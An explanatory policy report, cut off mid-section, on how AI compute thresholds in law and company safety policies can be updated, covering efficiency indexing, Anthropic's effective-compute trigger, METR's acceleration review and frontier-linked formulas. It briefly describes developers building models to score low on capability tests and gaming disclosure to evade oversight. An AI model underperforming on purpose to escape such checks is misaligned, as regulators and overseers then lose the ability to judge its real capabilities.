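# Updating AI capability thresholds: automatic formulas compared with decisions by a technical body or conference of parties

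## Why AI thresholds go out of date and the two ways to move them

A capability threshold is a measured level above which an AI model is subject to extra duties or a ban. Typical duties are to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft. Laws and draft treaties usually define the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set one at 10^26.

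AI thresholds go out of date because developers find cheaper ways to train models and also train much bigger ones. A threshold that separated exceptional models from ordinary ones may no longer do so three years later. Lawmakers can plan for this by writing a formula for updating the threshold into the rule, or by giving some body the power to change it.

### What the line is for, and why it counts operations

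Training operations are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. These relationships are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy. They would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards each one needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, takes the same view. A badly placed threshold does more harm under an outright ban, because there is no second stage to correct the error.

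The usual way to measure capability directly is with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks used to score and compare models. But a model can be scored only after it has been built, and a company that wants to stay under a threshold can build a model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability. It is harder to get under a training compute threshold this way, because with the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model.

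A developer also knows the figure before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of the same name for the European Commission's research service, set out the arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The developer chooses how many of each to use before training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more laborious count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

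Outsiders can check the total by another route, without seeing the model at all:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of peak, which is within the normal range, the chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A cloud company that rents out chips already bills by the chip-hour, so it could do this calculation from its own records.

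Training compute is a weaker proxy for capability than it was when legislators adopted it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers now add capability after training, by letting a model reason for longer, sample many answers or work with tools. In its illustrative figures, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that computes more when it is used. Revising the training threshold cannot fully fix this. Ansari would still use the threshold to screen models, with further controls on their use.

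### Two trends that make a fixed number drift

Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. A convenient round figure for this improvement is threefold a year, close to the 2.83 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes from earlier work, though *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. As efficiency improves, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

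Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. Erben and colleagues put the growth at four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models (the most advanced of their day), a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU figure. A threshold set at the frontier therefore ends up well behind it, and the regulator has more and more models to examine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports similar growth at a lower level of compute, where two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 did when the article appeared.

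This growth is an observed trend and could slow. Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Keeping to it would have taken 10^27 FLOP. Training runs also have a maximum useful length, which Epoch AI puts at about nine months and expects developers to reach around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, so growth may slow after that unless companies make up the difference with more chips. A statute that multiplies the threshold by 4.5 each year assumes that companies will do so.

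### A fixed value that regulators update, or a value that moves by rule

Heim and Koessler distinguish two approaches. Lawmakers can set a fixed value and task regulators with updating it, or set a dynamic value that changes automatically according to set rules.

The dynamic approach is automatic indexing, in which a formula fixed in advance moves the threshold without a new decision. Heim and Koessler give the examples of a threshold set at the training compute of the highest-compute model so far, or at one-tenth of that amount. Both would be frontier-linked thresholds, meaning that they are defined relative to the largest training run. A formula could instead follow algorithmic efficiency or benchmark scores.

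The alternative is for a regulator, technical body, legislature or conference of the parties to decide on changes to the threshold. A conference of the parties is the regular meeting of a treaty's member states, which can take decisions under the treaty. In the EU, the European Commission can change a threshold through a delegated act, a rule that changes non-essential parts of a law unless the Parliament or Council objects.

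The two approaches are easy to combine. Heim and Koessler think that regulators should be free to change even a dynamic threshold, since no formula can account for a better understanding of which models are risky. Which approach is the default still matters a great deal in a political deadlock, when only a threshold set by formula keeps moving, for better or worse.

### Down or up?

Under both approaches, it is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. If better algorithms let a developer reach last year's dangerous capability with a third of the compute, the threshold has to fall by two thirds to keep covering that capability. But lowering it brings in start-ups and university groups, which are least able to meet the duties, and gives the regulator more models than it can examine. Heim and Koessler therefore see efficiency gains as a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise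 it.

Cheaper chips give a clearer reason to raise a compute threshold than better algorithms do, because they directly lower the cost of a training run that reaches it. Better algorithms make a run of 10^25 operations more worthwhile but no cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for such a run cost about $7 million in 2024. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, and three years at that rate would bring the cost down to about $2 million. Models above the threshold would be no more dangerous than before, but many more organisations could afford to build one. Raising the threshold exempts these organisations, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that society then accepts more risk.

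Suppose a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, efficiency improves threefold a year, and the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues give. After *t* years, a threshold that holds capability constant falls to 10^25 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP, while one that stays in proportion to the largest runs rises to 10^25 × 4.5^*t* FLOP.

| Years elapsed | Constant-capability line (FLOP) | Constant-frontier line (FLOP) | Ratio between them |
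|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 | about 180 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 | about 2,500 |

After three years, the upper line is about 2,500 times the lower one, although both are faithful updates of the same threshold. Adjusting the inputs does not close the gap, since the upper line still reaches 6.4 × 10^26 with fourfold annual growth.

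The lower line, which holds capability constant, is also a threshold fixed in effective compute. Effective compute is the training compute a model would have needed with the methods of a reference date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. In year three the gain is 27, so a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP by the methods of year zero. Fixing the threshold this way is like fixing a tax allowance in the prices of a base year. But AI has no agreed measure of efficiency comparable to a price index, so Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

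Legislators have to decide what a threshold is for before they choose a formula to update it. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator with limited staff can examine them properly. For that purpose it should rise with the frontier, because lowering it would mostly bring in older models that nobody is worried about. Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a regime that prohibits training above the threshold so that nobody builds a catastrophically dangerous model. If better methods make such a model possible below the threshold, the threshold must come down. Both positions are right for the kind of law they assume, so a legislature cannot choose between them on technical grounds until it has decided which law it is writing.

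Even a legislature that wants to hold *risk* constant should hesitate before tying the threshold to efficiency gains alone. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of these gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. If defences improve, for example because software companies use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, a given capability does less harm than before, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

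### Three tests for any revision rule

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to adjust a threshold: linking it dynamically to the frontier, reviewing it at fixed intervals, and having a standing expert body assess it on an ongoing basis. Their objections concern how easily a method can be manipulated, how predictable it is for industry, and how well it responds to surprises. These three tests apply to any rule for moving a threshold, whatever its purpose.

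Manipulability is how easily a company can shift a threshold, or its own position relative to it, without changing the risk its models pose. The main method is strategic disclosure, which means releasing, withholding or timing information to move a threshold in one's own favour. A frontier-linked formula is vulnerable because a leading laboratory can affect the threshold by announcing or concealing its largest training run. Deciding bodies are also vulnerable, since companies can schedule their development around a known review date, or reveal a capability they don't plan to deploy to sway the assessors. A method does well on this criterion if no company can gain an advantage by choosing what to reveal or when.

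Predictability for industry depends on lead times. According to Erben and colleagues, developers plan infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training starts, commit the computing resources in the last two weeks or so, and then train for two to six months. A threshold rule is predictable if a developer knows, when it commits the money, whether the finished model will fall above or below the threshold. Formulas are not always more predictable than a body's decisions, since a formula tied to the largest training run depends on what a competitor does next month. A formula with a fixed yearly rate is perfectly predictable, and a body can come close to that if it publishes the range in which it expects to set future thresholds, as Erben and colleagues recommend, and sets each one with room for growth. If it reviews thresholds every six months, it would need to allow for the largest runs to roughly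 double between reviews.

Response to surprises is how well a threshold handles sudden jumps in capability. A good result is that models with unexpectedly dangerous capabilities come under the rules before they are in wide use. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold overnight. A frontier-linked threshold stays where it is, because the largest training run has not changed. A threshold that falls threefold a year needs about two years to catch up.

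The importance of this last test depends on how often such jumps happen, and expert opinion on that has shifted. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. A year later Heim co-wrote the study for the Commission, which says that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. That study tentatively favours ongoing assessment by a standing body, because such a body can react between reviews. This makes thresholds less predictable for developers, since a threshold may move while a model is still in training.

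## A trigger adjusted for algorithmic efficiency: Anthropic's effective compute rule

The EU and the United States wrote fixed numbers into their rules and left the updating to officials. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, came closer to automatic indexing. From 2023 until February 2026 its safety policy called for new tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold. As a formula:

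effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly 11,000 times as much. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year over the four years between them, it improved by a factor of 81 (3^4), and effective compute grew about 900,000 times. The paper puts the growth closer to ten million times when it also counts improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.

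An auditor can work out training compute from the chips used and the hours they ran, but someone has to estimate the efficiency gain, and that estimate depends heavily on what they choose to count.

### How the fourfold trigger worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, with stricter security and deployment measures at each level, and promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the measures in place. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better algorithms. A trigger based on raw FLOP would have missed gains from better algorithms, so Anthropic committed to test for warning signs of the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also committed to test every three months to catch improvements made after training.

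The policy also included a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. A model that passed with a sixfold margin could grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still have a margin of 1.5.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, used the fourfold figure to help decide which models needed the full set of tests. Staff first ran a less intensive preliminary assessment. The full tests followed if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them, meaning at least a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation (ways of drawing out what a model can do) had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order them at any time.

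Anthropic's metric is based on scaling trends and accounts for both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. A K-fold rise means the new model performs as well as the initial one would have with K times the training compute. To calculate this, a company would usually train a series of models by one recipe, with increasing amounts of compute, and plot their scores. It would then read off the curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new model. Suppose the last fully tested model used 10^25 FLOP, and the new one used 2 × 10^25 but scores as well as the old recipe would at 5 × 10^25. Effective compute has risen fivefold, a factor of 2 from extra compute and 2.5 from efficiency, so the full tests begin, whereas a fourfold trigger in raw FLOP would not have fired.

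Anthropic faced about the easiest form of the measurement problem. Each full assessment reset the reference point, so the company needed to know the gain over months, not years, and it could use its own models and data. It still had no metric for post-training improvements, so it counted them in calendar time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal Anthropic estimate of threefold a year for such improvements. At that rate, six months of them would amount to a factor of about 1.7, but the company did not write that figure into the rule.

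The second version extended the interval for post-training improvements from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) also lists lapses from the first year. The most recent evaluations had finished three days late. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, which the company's methods could not predict with confidence anyway. Some tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step.

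That last lapse matters for any efficiency-adjusted trigger, because a poorly tested model looks less efficient than it is and the trigger fires late. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's alignment stress-testing team conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but thought the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. Someone in the same discussion complained that Anthropic had promised only to do preliminary assessments "routinely", when it could have promised full ones at least every six months. The complaint is fair, because a formula can update a threshold automatically only if someone is required to measure its inputs.

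### From a multiplier to a calendar

Anthropic's changelog records no change to the trigger in the two versions of 2025. The third version, a complete rewrite from February 2026, removed the fourfold rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, instead sets a schedule under which the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, the company publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, though the policy does not define "significantly" numerically in either case.

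The changelog gives no separate reason for dropping the trigger, but Anthropic's general reasoning probably covers it. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and it now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. In 2024 it had already warned that specific testing methods become outdated as research advances. Competition was another motive for the rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. That argument applies less to a testing trigger, which takes staff time but does not oblige a company to stop.

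How much Anthropic gave up depends on how fast AI improves. Version 3.4 describes, for example, a year in which compute and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". A fourfold rise then takes about seven and a half months, so a report every three to six months is stricter than the old formula. Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years' progress in one year, or an 81-fold scaleup. A fourfold rise then takes under four months, so one could happen entirely between two reports six months apart. The old formula would have triggered more often automatically, while the new policy requires a person to judge that a model is significantly better.

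### How researchers estimate the gain

The figure of roughly threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its year, with the year term capturing better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

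This estimate is historical because its data end in 2023 and because it is based on error in predicting ordinary text, a measure that leaves out most of what developers now add after training.

Estimates based on capability are higher and much more scattered. As a direct check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) pairs models that were once at the frontier with later models that match them using less compute, then converts each saving to a yearly rate. The savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because few pairs of models qualify. Converting to a yearly rate also magnifies small chance differences. A fivefold difference between two models released a month apart becomes 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year.

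Barnett cites a range of 3- to 60-fold progress a year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and the higher ones come from Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). The estimates differ partly because of disagreement about what to include. Multiplying threefold progress in training by Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold for post-training gives ninefold, which is close to the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but sixtyfold is harder to reach this way.

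*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a different difficulty because it finds that the efficiency gain depends on the size of the model. It estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold over the past decade at 2023 levels of compute, while Ho and colleagues estimate 22,000-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, known as the Chinchilla result, contributes a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contribute 2.6. The remaining factor of about 350 comes from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

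The transformer's advantage grows with compute. For tiny models of 10^16 FLOP, the paper estimates that the decade's gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold it attributes to better hardware. Spread evenly over ten years, the three totals come to gains of 2.7, 2.25 and 1.35 times a year.

The formula at the start of this section is therefore a simplification, because the efficiency gain in a given year depends on scale. A regulator adjusting a threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs the gain at that scale, where each experiment costs millions of dollars. Cheaper experiments on small models would understate the gain.

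Spreading the measured efficiency gain evenly over the years is also misleading, because the switch to the transformer makes up 72 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. A threshold that fell by a constant percentage each year would have been too low just before the transformer arrived and too high just after.

### What the range does to a threshold

Suppose again that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls as algorithmic efficiency improves, to hold capability constant. The last column of the table starts from Heim and Koessler's estimate that a run of that size cost $7 million in 2024.

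| Assumed gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Threshold after one year (FLOP) | Cost of a run that size, 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 5.5 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | Low end of Barnett's range | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| 10 | Median direct estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.0 × 10^24 | $700,000 |
| 60 | High end of Barnett's range | 1.7 × 10^23 | $120,000 |
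| 400 | Highest direct estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.5 × 10^22 | $18,000 |

A threshold adjusted for a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is 20 times higher after one year than one adjusted for a sixtyfold gain, and 400 times higher after two. After one year, the threefold rate gives a threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which applies to companies that can spend millions on a training run. The sixtyfold rate gives 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which also applies to many university groups and is not far above 10^23 FLOP, a level that more than 200 models had passed some time ago.

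A wrong guess does harm in either direction. If the law assumes that algorithmic efficiency rises threefold in a year and it actually rises sixtyfold, then after a year a developer can stay under the threshold with a model equivalent to 2 × 10^26 FLOP by the methods of the reference date, twenty times the level the legislators intended. In the reverse case, the threshold applies to models at a twentieth of the intended level.

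If the high estimates are right, a fixed threshold would be off by a factor of 60, compared with 20 for a cautious index. For a legislature that wants to hold capability constant, uncertainty about the rate is therefore a reason to index slowly rather than not at all.

The past rate may also be a bad guide to the next few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that efficiency gains come from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early, and that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run. If that speeds up progress, an index calibrated on data from 2012 to 2023 would fall too slowly.

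### An efficiency-adjustable threshold for reporting

The US executive order of 2023 prompted an early proposal to adjust its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, then a year after the order a company could reach the performance that worried the drafters with about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and would not have to report it.

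Under the proposal, regulators would first decide which level of capability deserved attention and estimate how much compute standard methods then needed to reach it. If the estimate was 10^26 operations, a company using standard methods would report when it used more than that. A company with better methods would report whenever it reached the same capability with less compute. Anthropic conceded that regulators would have to predict how much compute each level of capability would need and agree on what counts as a standard method. They would also have to revise that baseline as advanced methods became standard.

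A good reply is that complicated rules are harder to enforce, and a reporting rule only has to catch the most powerful models of the moment. A company that matches last year's frontier with a third of the compute has built a model whose capabilities the government already knows about. New frontier models will still exceed the threshold as long as the largest training runs keep growing.

The reply assumes that the most capable models are also those trained with the most compute, which a large enough jump in efficiency would make false. It also does not carry over to rules with more serious consequences than a report. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a regime in which developers would need a regulator's approval before training and before release, and it lists the possible inadequacy of a compute threshold among five major challenges. According to the reply, a threshold meant to enforce a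 long pause could probably only slow progress unless chip production were also limited.

### Heim and Koessler's case against regulatory use

Heim and Koessler call effective compute highly promising. In a first-pass ranking of metrics, they rate it as more closely correlated with risk than training compute and expect it to need less frequent updating. They recommend it for internal use by companies and cite Anthropic's policy as an example. But they advise regulators against using it because a developer knows the figure only after training, outsiders need private data to check it, and companies can game it.

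The timing objection is strong against a rule like Anthropic's, which measures each model. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can only forecast an untrained model's performance, and they consider such forecasts highly unreliable. Even after training, the figure depends on when the model is tested and which prompting techniques are allowed. Post-training work can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which is enough on its own to set off a fourfold trigger.

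But a regulator could publish one efficiency figure for the whole industry each January instead of measuring each model. A developer would multiply its planned FLOP by that figure before committing any money, so the rule would be as predictable as a fixed threshold for the year ahead. However, a company with unusually good methods would get the same figure as everyone else, so the rule would miss the unexpectedly capable models that an efficiency adjustment should catch.

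Private data are a harder problem, as events at Anthropic in 2026 illustrate. Under its current policy, the company considers its threshold for AI-driven acceleration met if it observes or expects the rate of progress to double and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report expressed less confidence in this conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

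METR had far better access than most outsiders get. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11 weeks of work with internal performance data, compute and staffing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

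These differences are larger than they look because Anthropic's definition uses the speed-up as an exponent. A baseline of ninefold a year becomes about 11-fold (9^1.1) at the bottom of METR's range and about 585-fold (9^2.9) at the top.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared the acceleration threshold met. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived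 from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

A regulator with legal powers could solve the secrecy problem by demanding the redacted evidence, but the evidence would still be ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

How easily developers can game the trigger depends on the performance measure. Heim and Koessler consider prediction error fairly robust, but it reveals little about what a model can do in the world. Benchmarks are closer to real abilities but easier to game. If an index lowers the threshold whenever the industry becomes more efficient, every developer also gains from hiding efficient methods, or from keeping its most efficient models out of the sample until the year's figure is published.

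### Could an official statistic do better?

Heim and Koessler suggest that a solution might be a standard measure of AI performance, a "GDP per capita" for AI, perhaps built on a fixed basket of benchmarks. A statistical office would choose the basket and a reference date, and set rules for how hard testers try to draw out each model's abilities. It would also have to report the efficiency gain separately for different scales of training, since a figure from small models would mislead anyone setting a threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

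An office of this kind could publish its figure before developers commit money, which would answer the timing objection. It could also collect confidential data under a legal duty and publish only the result. This would protect companies less than in most industries, because so few companies train frontier models that an average may reveal one company's progress. Heim and Koessler worry that publishing effective compute would expose companies' algorithmic progress to competitors. The office would have to choose between publishing a figure precise enough to adjust a threshold and protecting companies' secrets.

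Gaming would be the most persistent problem. An efficiency statistician would depend on a handful of companies for both the compute figures and access to the models, whereas price statisticians can send someone to a shop. Those companies would know that a low figure reduces their obligations. Random audits of training records would help with the compute figures, but nobody can audit a method that a company has not yet used in a declared model.

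Statistical offices also revise their figures. If the office first reports a threefold efficiency gain and later corrects it to sixfold, the threshold should have been half as high, but by then developers have trained and perhaps released their models. Tax authorities can tolerate such errors because inflation estimates are rarely wrong by a factor of two, whereas efficiency estimates currently differ by a factor of 20.

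Because these figures are so uncertain, the statistic would be more useful as evidence for a body that decides on thresholds than as an input to a formula. A legislature that still wants some automatic adjustment could write a cautious fixed rate into law, such as halving the threshold every year. That rate is near the slow end of the estimates for large models, requires no measurement, and would let developers plan years ahead. The body could then lower the threshold further if the statistic or a single alarming model justified it.

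## A threshold tied to the largest training run

Nobody can yet produce a reliable statistic of algorithmic efficiency. The size of the largest training run is much easier to establish, because the company that did the run has records of it. The usual frontier-linked formula covers every model within a factor of ten of that run:

threshold = training compute of the largest run to date ÷ 10

If the threshold is one-tenth of the largest training run so far, and that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. When a company completes a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26. It cannot fall, because smaller runs don't change the record. Epoch AI uses a similar relative definition in its research, where a "frontier model" is one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released.

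### Who would report what

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a version that a regulator could run. Every three months, the regulator sets the threshold at one-tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model. Any model that a company trains over the next three months with more compute than that threshold carries extra reporting or transparency duties.

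The regulator would need a trustworthy figure for computing power from the company with the largest training run, and early notice from every company planning a run near the threshold. For the EU's fixed threshold, Erben and colleagues suggest that a company first notify the regulator a few weeks before training, once it has decided how much computing power to allocate. This notice would give the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the length of the run and the basic design of the model. The company would send a fuller report after training and another once the model is final. The same sequence would work for a moving threshold.

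Erben and colleagues also want each company to report both the hardware-based and the parameter-based estimate of its training compute, which can differ by a factor of two. If the threshold is tied to the largest training run and the company with that run overstates its compute by a factor of two, the threshold doubles for every company, whereas the same error under a fixed threshold affects only the company that makes it.

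Public estimates of the largest training run in late 2026 differ by nearly a factor of two. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run is therefore either about 5 × 10^25 or almost 10^26 FLOP, depending on which figure the regulator accepts.

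A regulator could establish the size of the largest training run by demanding companies' records, but only from companies under its jurisdiction. Legislators would also have to decide whether unreleased models count. Excluding them would let a company keep the threshold low by not releasing its largest model, while including them would make the threshold depend on models that no outsider has seen.

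### How many models each rule would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above various thresholds up to 2028. They worked from Epoch AI's database of notable models, using 296 entries from 2017 to 2023, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They projected the world's total computing for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in their data and a published forecast of 3.4-fold, to which they gave three times the weight.
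2. They assumed that 40 percent of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen since 2017. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 90 percent of it.
4. They drew models at random until they had used up the compute, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying inputs.

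The forecast is for 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81), where both ranges are 90 percent intervals. Under the factor-of-ten rule, the median forecast is only 14 to 16 models a year.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the figures for the fixed thresholds are running totals and the last one is a yearly count. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives a rough comparison of new models:

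| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

In 2028, the frontier-linked rule would bring in about a third as many new models as the 10^25 threshold, but in 2026 it would do barely better than a fixed 10^26 threshold. If duties are permanent once they apply to a model, the rule would still cover about 60 models by the end of the four years.

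The last column stays flat because growth in total compute cancels out. In the simulation, models ten times as large get about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of sizes holds about the same number of models. It follows that:

yearly models within a factor of ten ≈ 2.3 ÷ (largest run's share of that year's training compute)

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Kumar and Manning let the share vary mostly between 5 and 50 percent, around a midpoint of 16 percent. The midpoint gives 14 or 15 models, a share of 5 percent gives 46, and a share of 50 percent gives 5.

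So the steady count depends on assuming that the industry stays about as concentrated as it has been. If many more companies train at the largest scale, the regulator's workload grows under this rule too. The historical count varied widely, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts fall within the simulation's 90 percent intervals, but that is a fairly weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data that included those years.

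Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run and the yearly number of notable models. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. A year later the gap is wider, with Epoch AI at 80 and Kumar and Manning at 47. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. For 2030, Epoch AI projects 235 models above 10^26 FLOP, with 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. It expects 11 models to be within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, but the two scenarios give 3 and 56.

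Developers rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to determine how many models have crossed each threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out, roughly on course for the 45 that Kumar and Manning projected by the end of that year. Training above 10^25 FLOP has since become routine for the largest companies. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month.

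Far fewer models are known to have crossed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gave estimates above that level only for Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra bring the number to four, against a forecast of 12 to 38 by the end of 2026. Secrecy explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a December 2026 statement by Anthropic, one of the leading developers, that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. This suggests that the forecasts for 10^26 are too high.

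### What Grok 3 would have done to the threshold

xAI's Grok 3 shows how abruptly the formula can act. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI, dates the model to 17 February 2025 and estimates its training compute at 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP. The previous record on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25.

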